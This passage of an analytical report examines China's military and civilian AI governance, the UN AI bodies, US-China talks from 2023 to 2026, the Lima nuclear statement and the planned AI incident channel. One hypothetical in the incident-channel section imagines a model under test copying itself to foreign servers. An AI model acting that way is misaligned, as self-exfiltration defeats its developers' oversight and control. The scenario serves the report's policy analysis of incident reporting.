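Of the five ideas, sovereign equality could matter most in direct talks. China developed it further in a July 2026 position paper on cyber governance, which it took to a UN meeting on information technology and international security. According to ChinaTechNews, China wrote that countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty" and may choose their own paths of development. This principle gives China a ready reason to decline inspections, though it doesn't forbid them, because inviting inspectors is itself an exercise of sovereignty. China's attachment to sovereignty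 is a likelier obstacle to verification, the fourth step of safety exchange, than its attachment to the UN, and it would also be an obstacle in talks at the UN.

China returned to military AI in its arms control white paper of 27 November 2025, four months after leaving its views on the subject out of its plan for AI. The white paper, China's first on arms control in twenty years, is about nuclear weapons, missiles and non-proliferation, but it also lists AI with outer space and cyberspace as a new field of international security. On military uses, it largely repeats the earlier papers' calls for restraint by the major powers, human control over weapons and a role for the UN.

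Geopolitechs' article on the 2026 REAIM summit reproduces what appears to be another official statement, which repeats most of this but also asks countries to "earnestly safeguard strategic balance and stability". The mention of strategic balance is the most interesting part for a bilateral exchange, because that balance exists among a few nuclear powers and most UN members can neither upset nor repair it. China also asks for broad consensus in the statement, but doesn't explain how states outside that balance would help to keep it.

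### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In its 2025 Action Plan, China asked for two UN bodies on AI to start work soon. The General Assembly created both a month later, on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss such findings and compare policies, held its first session in July 2026.

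The Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. If the panel found that a kind of image-recognition software failed in fog, it could report the finding for self-driving cars but could not advise armies that select targets with the same software. The Dialogue could likewise discuss rules for the cars but not for the armies. China's support for these bodies therefore neither shows that it wants a UN rule on military AI nor creates one.

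The two UN bodies would also have trouble creating a civilian rule. As Magliveras points out, neither can lead to binding regulation, and no one at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. He concludes that the UN is leaving a space for organisations like WAICO. He may overrate WAICO, since coordinating its members' rules is not the same as making law for them, but his account of how little the UN bodies can require is fair.

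The United States opposes them anyway. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This objection resembles the one it had made to the Assembly's exchanges on military AI, and it has the same weakness. Washington's wish to object early is still understandable, because a summary of evidence may later supply the wording of a resolution, and a country that leads in AI has more to lose from common rules than one trying to catch up.

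On 24 November 2026, Guterres asked the Security Council to use the two bodies to agree on baselines for the most advanced AI systems and on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech, he treated warfare separately, repeating his call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and saying that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. But he also said that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring.

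That observation points to the one way the civilian bodies could help a military exchange. Armed forces increasingly adapt general-purpose models built by companies. If the panel described a sound method for finding out when such a model gives confident but wrong answers, American and Chinese officers could apply it to their own systems without first having to invent a shared method. Nobody could require them to do so, and the United States might avoid anything associated with the panel.

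### Two agendas

China's civilian and military AI agendas differ in almost every practical respect, though they use similar language. Both call for a "people-centred" approach and risk-based testing, and both end with a role for the UN.

| | Civilian AI | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main Chinese texts | The 2023 initiative, apart from one sentence; the 2025 Action Plan | Papers for the CCW; the April 2025 submission; the arms control white paper |
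| New bodies since 2023 | WAICO, which China founded; the UN panel and Global Dialogue, which it supports | None proposed by China |
| Decisions | WAICO can vote if consensus fails | Consensus in the CCW |
| Offers to other states | Training, open-source software, joint laboratories | Further exchanges of views |
| Testing | Shared information and mutual recognition of assessments | Each state tests according to its national conditions |

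China keeps adding civilian initiatives. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* reports that Chinese ministries released another plan, this one on AI ethics, the day after the WAICO signing and placed it within the UN's Pact for the Future. On the military side, China repeated its principles from one paper to the next, and in three years it proposed no organisation, fund or procedure for the many military uses of AI that fall between autonomous weapons and payroll software.

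This makes some common descriptions of Chinese policy misleading. China does support a UN framework for AI, as officials say, but most of the documents showing this are about civilian technology. The Action Plan omits military AI, and WAICO and the two UN bodies exclude it, so none of them shows that China has reserved the subject for the UN. The 2023 initiative has one sentence on military AI, which addresses how major countries should behave but not where they should meet.

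## The 2024 talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

A month after Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, he agreed to hold talks on AI with the United States alone. Over the next year the two governments held one round of official AI talks and reached one agreement on nuclear weapons. Each government published accounts of the meetings, known as readouts, and the Chinese readouts are direct evidence of how China connects such talks with the UN.

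### The summit of November 2023

Xi and Biden met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. Shortly before the meeting, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads (Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*). They announced no such promise and, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, did not even set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides said instead that Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

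Lawfare found this unsurprising, because the two countries seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI. The United States had also promised the year before to keep humans in control of its nuclear decisions, so it was asking China to match an existing promise and had little new to offer in return.

The presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, but they described the purpose differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes the talks as a way to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them under "dialogue and cooperation", beside a working group on narcotics, and does not mention risk. Xi also complained about American export controls and asked the United States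 to lift its sanctions. Washington wanted specialists to discuss dangers, while Beijing seems to have hoped for cooperation and fewer restrictions.

The presidents also restored several lapsed military channels, including defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and telephone calls between theatre commanders. Neither government linked these channels to AI in its readout, although a commander could presumably use the calls to tell the other side that a drone had strayed.

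Both governments listed upholding the UN Charter among the principles for their relations. Xi added that the two countries, as major powers, should coordinate on international issues and connect their initiatives "for synergy to the benefit of the world". On this view, direct dealings between them can contribute to wider arrangements.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

US secretary of state Antony Blinken and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold their countries' first formal talks on AI, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa. The State Department was already pressing China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

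American officials tried to keep expectations low. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024), they wanted an exchange of views and no joint statement. They ruled out joint technical work and any negotiation over export controls. But they planned to discuss the military and national security uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024).

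The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included the Department of Commerce. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry, so if the lists are complete, the talks did not include the people who would have to carry out most measures on military AI.

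The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with the Chinese account in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | AI safety and the management of risk | AI risks, global governance, and AI's role in economic and social development |
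| Global rules | A growing consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A framework and standards based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| What comes next | Open lines of communication | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Even Biden's former officials disagree about how useful the meeting was. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. His account deserves some weight because of his role, but he uses it to argue for much tighter export controls, and the Chinese delegation included agencies that regulate AI and fund research on it. Sullivan (2026) concedes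 in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the talks produced no significant results, but says both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

The American aims were more ambitious than the readouts suggest. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that the United States wanted to rank military uses of AI by risk, exchange information on how each side tests and evaluates its systems, and obtain a Chinese commitment on nuclear weapons. An exchange on testing would have reached the third step of safety exchange. There is no sign that it took place, and Washington's refusal to collaborate on technology would have limited it anyway.

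The newspaper also reported that China had rejected the nuclear commitment in Geneva. It attributed this to Chhabra, who had spoken at a conference in Washington, but paraphrased him. It did not report China's reason, so the refusal is not evidence that China objected to a bilateral forum.

McGuire calls the Geneva talks the only such dialogue held under Biden. In July 2024 China suspended separate arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute that was also unrelated to the choice of forum.

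### The UN in China's account of Geneva

At the bilateral talks, China said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. In the same sentence it said that it stood ready to coordinate with "the international community, including the U.S.", on a global framework. As the channelling reading predicts, China thus presented the talks as one contribution to rules that all states would share, and did not suggest that the UN's role made them improper.

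Some of the vocabulary also matches what China tells the UN. Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, a translation of the fuller Chinese readout, includes the phrases "people-centred" and "using AI for good", which correspond to two of the five principles that China sent to Guterres a year later. This is weak evidence, because Chinese officials use these phrases about AI almost everywhere. The sentence about the UN matters more because it gives the bilateral talks a purpose.

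The United States also linked the Geneva talks to global rules, but unlike China, it did not reserve the leading role for the UN. One American official told reporters that the United States was competing with China "to shape the rules of the road" but wanted to find out whether all countries could accept some of them. The official cited the General Assembly's first AI resolution, adopted that March, and said that the United States had negotiated "very hard" with China over its text.

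### The agreement in Lima

On 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima for the last time as presidents and agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint document, so the agreement is recorded only in matching sentences in the two governments' readouts.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) also says the presidents agreed to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but neither of the other points. The ministry added both a few hours later in a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

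China's main readout gives no sign that it had agreed to anything on conventional military AI. The delay may have been routine, since the later summary was meant to supply more detail, but it suggests that China did not want to draw attention to the subject. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* makes a similar point about the sentence on nuclear weapons, which China placed at the end of the main part of its readout.

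The sentence on military AI has a Chinese origin. The White House used the same two adjectives, "prudent" and "responsible", as China's 2023 initiative. American officials had their own reasons to favor "responsible", which appears in the US Declaration, but "prudent" came from China's papers. In direct talks, China got the United States to repeat part of a Chinese text, even though it had declined to endorse the US Declaration on responsible military AI.

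In their accounts of the Lima meeting, both governments also note that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI earlier that year. According to the Chinese spokesperson's summary, the presidents affirmed the need to deal with AI risks "on this basis", meaning the earlier dialogue and the two resolutions. The White House also says the presidents built on both. Neither government said it would take the agreement on nuclear weapons to the UN.

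### What the agreement covers

The agreement concerns one decision, and a great deal happens before and after it. Suppose that a warning satellite mistakes sunlight on high clouds for missile launches, and that both countries use AI throughout their command systems:

1. Software classifies the flashes as an attack by twenty missiles.
2. A second program estimates their targets and calculates that they will land in fifteen minutes.
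3. A third compares possible responses and recommends launching before the missiles arrive.
4. The country's leader reads the recommendation and decides.
5. An automated network carries the order to the missile crews.

The Lima agreement clearly requires a human only at the fourth stage. A leader who approved the launch would satisfy it even if all of their information came from software and was wrong. The governments did not define "human control" or specify how much time or independent information the leader must have.

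The statement also does not specifically address conventional weapons, although they can affect nuclear stability. The Washington Times describes one such danger, AI that combines data from many sensors to track mobile missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces in this way might use them sooner. Chinese military writers have raised the same concern. Only the sentence about prudence in the Lima readouts applies here.

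There is also no way to check compliance. A real inspection would have to examine the systems that each country guards most closely. Sullivan notes that missiles can be counted, but that an algorithm's capabilities are much harder to discern. Outsiders also know less about the Chinese system. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm institute finds that China has released little official information about its nuclear command structure, while the United States has historically published a great deal. Her study is summarised in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026).

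The agreement is therefore at the first step of safety exchange, and it will last only as long as both governments support it. A reporter asked Sullivan that day whether the incoming Trump administration would carry it out, and he said he had received no assurances, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

### Whether the agreement cost China anything

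China arguably gave up nothing by making this promise. No major power was known to be planning to let a computer start a nuclear war, and nobody was entitled to check that the promise was kept. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of a computer starting a nuclear war, and he later wrote that hardly any reasonable person would be in favour of allowing it.

Sullivan replies that nothing like this is easy to get from Beijing. The sentence took more than a year to negotiate according to his essay, and nearly a year according to his interview with Amanpour and Company. He says Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between China and its partner. He also told the reporters in Lima that governments have to start somewhere,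 and that basic principles could become a foundation for further work on AI and nuclear risks.

The long negotiation shows that China was reluctant to agree, but not that it gave up anything it valued. China might have considered the concession harmless and withheld it in the hope of getting something in return. The risk of annoying Russia was a more real drawback, though it was diplomatic and required no change in China's forces.

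The agreement may also have slightly limited China's military options. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", that could launch missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. A country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to want a similar system because it has more to fear from a surprise attack. China had about 500 warheads in early 2024 and the United States had 3,708, according to estimates cited by RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore. If Chinese planners ever considered automatic retaliation, the agreement ruled out an option of some value. There is no public evidence that they did, and they could consider it again because compliance isn't verified.

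McGuire accepts that the agreement was sensible and important but doubts it can serve as a model. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only case in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI, and he expects China to refuse anything that would slow its AI development. This criticism is better than calling the agreement worthless, because it explains why further agreements might not follow. It applies less well to crisis channels or accident notices, which would not slow either country's AI development.

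China had declined the Seoul summit's broader wording on nuclear weapons two months before Lima. When a reporter asked whether China had changed its position, Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside. Whatever its reasons, China settled a question about nuclear weapons with the United States alone, despite its preference for the UN.

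### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of 2026

The same subject came up eighteen months later at a multilateral meeting, the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Under the treaty, most countries forgo nuclear weapons, and five nuclear powers, including China and the United States, promise to pursue disarmament. Its members work by consensus, as in the CCW, so China could have supported a rule on AI there without risking being outvoted on its details.

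Many governments wanted the conference's final document to call for human control over nuclear command, control and communications. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) among those that supported some version of this. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was dropped from the draft. The conference then ended without an agreed document, so the wording would have had no formal effect even if it had stayed in.

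Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That goes further than the evidence about China. Rauf (2026) writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that only Russia opposed the language in earlier drafts. Neither account gives China's position on that language.

China's own documents for the conference do not mention AI. Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, spoke in the opening debate about no first use of nuclear weapons, missile defence and the duty of the largest nuclear powers to disarm first (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). The delegation kept to the same themes in the committee on disarmament. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) proposes twenty-five elements, none of which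 repeats the sentence that Xi accepted in Lima.

China may have had other priorities, since a treaty on no first use would constrain nuclear powers far more than a sentence about AI. It may also have wanted to avoid contradicting Russia in public, which would fit Sullivan's account of why the Lima agreement took so long. Another reason may be China's view, stated in the working paper, that no measures on nuclear transparency or risk reduction apply universally. That view favours arrangements tailored to particular countries over a general rule on command systems. But China had not voted against the General Assembly's resolution on human control of nuclear command a few months earlier, so it was not hostile to the idea in every multilateral forum.

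None of this indicates that China thinks the subject belongs only in the UN. When China wants to reserve a nuclear question for one forum, it says so. In the same working paper, it called the Conference on Disarmament "the only appropriate forum" for negotiating a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, but it made no such claim about AI and nuclear command.

China also does not accept a proposal just because it is multilateral. Sun rejected a "multilateral nuclear arms control and strategic stability dialogue" proposed by an unnamed country, evidently the United States, as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. He objected to the demands that China expected to face in the dialogue. China also wants the five nuclear powers to carry out their January 2022 joint statement on preventing nuclear war, so it is comfortable working in small groups on some nuclear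 questions.

Sun's speech bears on the second step of safety exchange because he said that China had notified "relevant countries" before test launches of ballistic missiles. China has therefore accepted, at least sometimes, that it should warn particular governments about a military event they might misread. Giving notice before the test of a large autonomous system would follow the same principle, though China has not offered to do so.

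The conference also gave China a chance to take a bilateral result to a wider forum, as it might under the channelling reading. China could have quoted the Lima sentence in support of the governments that wanted language on human control, but it did not. Quoting it would have required no new concession, and most of those governments were from the developing world, whose support China usually seeks.

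## The US-China AI dialogue of 2026

While the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference was meeting in New York in May 2026, Xi Jinping and President Trump met in Beijing and agreed that their governments should resume talks on AI. China announced the agreement before the White House had formally done so. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on 19 May that the two countries, "as two leading AI powers", needed to work together on developing and governing AI. Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). China's haste to publicise the dialogue suggests that it does not consider bilateral talks on AI improper.

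In July, officials were planning September talks on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI a single sentence at the end. But Bessent had concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

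### The September agreement in two versions

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published a list of results. The table compares the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

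| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

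The wording of the two versions is so close that officials must have negotiated it together. The odd name comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology "super intelligence." Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but China kept "AI" throughout its own version.

The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment" matters more. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries were still setting up the dialogue (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*), so the Chinese wording, "agree on the establishment", was more accurate. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the New York talks of 20 September as the first.

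Xi had wanted more than this, at least in public. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi's position was also the easier one to take. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The United States would probably lose more from a limit that applied equally to both countries, because it is ahead. Still, it was the American president who held back from a stronger bilateral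 commitment in September 2026, because of competition.

### How the incident channel would work

Under the plan Bessent described, either government could promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving one of its AI models. Neither government has published much else about the plan. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

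The United States and China have announced only that a channel for AI incidents should exist. Some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but this overstates how developed the channel is. The 1963 US-Soviet memorandum creating the hotline specified the equipment and the cable route.

China's September list also contains a second, less noticed arrangement. After the eight numbered items, the ministry added that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. It did not mention AI there. Three imaginary incidents show how the two arrangements might divide the work:

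1. A Chinese company finds that a model it was testing has copied itself to servers abroad, some of them in the United States. This is the clearest case for the AI channel. American engineers could start looking for the copies as soon as they knew what to look for.
2. An unmanned American patrol boat loses its radio link and heads for a Chinese frigate. The frigate's captain needs an answer in minutes, and from the US Navy. The military memorandum would suit this case much better.
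3. A cyber weapon built on a commercial model spreads from its target into a power company's network. This is an incident involving a model, so it could belong in the AI channel, but reporting it would reveal a secret operation.

The third incident is the most troubling because each government would have a strong reason to keep quiet and could say that the other channel was the right one. An agreed list of reportable incidents and a promise not to treat a warning as an admission of fault would both help.

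### Why the Treasury leads the talks

In 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry led China's delegation to the AI talks in Geneva, and officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. In 2026 tariff negotiators took over the work. Analysts at Fudan University gave the practical reason that the trade teams already met often and had a stable relationship. They expected the AI dialogue to give more weight to trade matters as a result, including export controls.

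The American side also has a domestic reason. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which AI developers can choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead. Bessent therefore has some responsibility for frontier models at home as well as for trade with China.

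This arrangement could hinder the third step of safety exchange, the sharing of testing methods. In the 10 November speech, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". But Tanner and colleagues point out that the executive order does not directly mention testing. The government's main experience with testing is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to evaluate models from five leading American companies. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has only a consultative role under the order. Unless Bessent brings the center's specialists, the American delegation may not know enough about testing to exchange much.

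In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) similarly recommend that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts. They propose a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, limited to shared problems such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would keep export controls off the agenda.

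That is sensible advice for protecting the technical work, but it may be hard to follow when the same two delegations spend the rest of the day on trade. China has complained about American chip controls at every stage of these talks since 2023, and it would have one less reason to attend if the talks excluded them. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI dialogue, just as arms sales to Taiwan led China to suspend arms control talks in 2024.

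### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year, and they expected a fourth in Miami in December. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". On AI, the two governments gave three rather different accounts.

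| Source | What it reports | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Both sides agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | Spoken, without details |
| China's account | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Written |
| Bessent, 20 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Television interview |

The first two come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump's remark went further than his position in September, but it is unclear how far because he did not specify which guardrails he meant. The Chinese sentence covers all AI and does not single out weapons. It also seems to record a request rather than a shared decision, because *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and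 keep the technology under human control.

Only Bessent mentioned an agreement on military AI, telling CNBC after returning from Shenzhen that the two presidents had reached one (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. A week later, Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

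The gap has several possible explanations. The presidents may have agreed orally but left the sentence out of their statements because their officials had not settled the wording. Xi may have spoken generally about human control, consistent with the Chinese account, and Bessent may then have applied the remark to weapons. Or China may have accepted the point but preferred not to publish it, much as its main readout of the 2024 Lima meeting left out the sentence on military AI. Bessent was on the trip and had little obvious reason to invent the agreement, but he had reason to present the trip as a success, and he called the agreement one of its major achievements. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is much better documented because both governments published matching sentences.

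### What Bessent's wording would require

Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent at more length as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first statement is much broader, since it covers any military decision and not only major actions.

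The first half would require a person to take part in firing the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. If that meant approving each shot, the guns would be useless. The second half would permit them, since defending one ship is probably not a major military action. A program that launched a hundred missiles at another country's airfields without human approval would violate both halves.

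The second half is the more likely meaning, because the first, read strictly, would conflict with American policy. The Pentagon permits autonomous weapons subject to review by senior officials. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered an update of that policy within 90 days and told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Because his administration wanted fewer restrictions in June, it is unlikely to have promised in November that a person would take part in every use of force.

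Even the second half would be imprecise. Bessent did not say what makes an action major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who chose the targets a month earlier was involved in the attack. China could accept such a sentence as easily as the United States could, because China's 2022 paper for the CCW already allowed highly autonomous weapons under human control.

A vague agreement could still be useful. If a Chinese officer proposed letting software start an attack on its own, a colleague could object that Xi had promised otherwise. But the objection would work only if people in the Chinese armed forces had heard of the promise, and Beijing has not published one.

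That same week in Geneva, American diplomats were reportedly helping to weaken the CCW's mandate on autonomous weapons. The Trump administration thus appears more willing to accept a principle of human involvement in a conversation with China than in a text that might become law.

### Whether the dialogue includes military AI

Neither government mentioned armed forces in its description of the dialogue. The phrase "risks and benefits related to AI" is broad enough to include them, but the officials who run the dialogue come from finance and trade, and the defence ministries have no announced role. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of testing models before release, which refers to commercial products. He also said the exchange should cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which could apply to weapons.

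Even if the dialogue never covered the armed forces, the American and Chinese militaries could apply any testing methods it produced to the commercial models they adapt, without showing each other how they did so.

By early December there was no clear public sign that the dialogue had held a session of its own or that anyone could use the incident channel. The talks were still due on 17 November. The Shenzhen meeting was supposed to "advance" the dialogue, according to The Straits Times, and the two governments may regard it as the exchange they had promised for that month. On the four steps of safety exchange, the elements of the 2026 track stand as follows:

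| Element | Step it would reach | What the governments had done |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in military decisions | First | One government reported an agreement |
| Channel for AI incidents | Second | Both announced it |
| Military memorandum on crises | Second | The armed forces agreed to conclude it |
| Exchange of testing practices | Third | The United States said it expected one |

Without a working channel, the dialogue remains at its first step, which is shared statements. It has barely reached that step on military AI, because a shared statement requires both governments to make it. Neither government's September text mentions inspections or any other form of verification.

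The agenda is more ambitious than in 2024, when the Geneva talks produced no incident channel. The main uncertainty is whether either government will do the tedious work of naming offices, agreeing on thresholds and testing the channel.

### References to the United Nations

In March 2026, two months before the Beijing summit, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon had asked American technology companies for unrestricted access to their AI systems. According to The Truth International, Jiang objected to using AI to seek absolute military dominance and said that letting algorithms "determine life and death" could erode accountability in war. He called for "human primacy" and warned of a future like the film *The Terminator*. He said that China was ready to work with other countries through the UN to develop global rules and prevent risks.

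Taken alone, this offer could support the exclusion reading, because Jiang, the Chinese military spokesman, was asked about American conduct and pointed to the UN rather than proposing talks with the Pentagon. But he was speaking about rules for everyone, and he did not say direct talks would be improper. By September the Chinese armed forces had agreed to conclude the memorandum on crises with the US military. China was thus pursuing general rules in the UN and addressing immediate dangers directly with the United States, as the channelling reading predicts.

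The other signs of channelling are weaker than in 2024. At the Geneva talks, China called the UN the main channel for governing AI. It did not mention the UN in the eight items of September 2026. The item on AI also leaves out "people-centred" and "major countries", the phrases that recur in China's UN papers. Guo's statement in May referred only to the "common welfare of the international community".

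The September text may omit the UN partly because the two sides negotiated the wording. The Trump administration rejects a UN role in controlling AI and would probably have refused to include a reference to one. For the Geneva talks, each side wrote its own account, so China could add what it liked. If China did give up a reference to the UN to get the dialogue, it evidently did not treat that reference as a condition for talking.

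The phrase "always under human control" is a better sign of UN influence. China used nearly the same words in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and applied them to weapons in its 2022 paper for the CCW, so Xi was asking Trump for something China had already proposed to all states. But the phrase is common, and American officials also talk about human control, so the resemblance proves little.

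Neither Chinese statement from September presents the dialogue as second best. On 28 September China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, the objection to a forum came from Trump, who opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination between the two countries.

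As far as is publicly known, China has not taken any result of the 2026 talks to the UN, and the talks have produced little that it could take there. The next session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, but China could still present a working incident channel there as a model for other countries. The United States might not object, since it sent a White House adviser to the first session in July 2026 despite its hostility to UN control of AI. China would have to take any result on weapons elsewhere, most obviously to the CCW's expert group, and would first have to confirm in writing what Bessent said its president had accepted.

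## Unofficial exchanges between American and Chinese experts

Since 2019, American and Chinese experts outside government have been discussing how military AI fails. Their governments announced a channel for AI incidents about seven years after these talks began. The talks are Track 2 dialogues, in which scholars, former officials and retired officers meet without speaking for their governments. The best documented one is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

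### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

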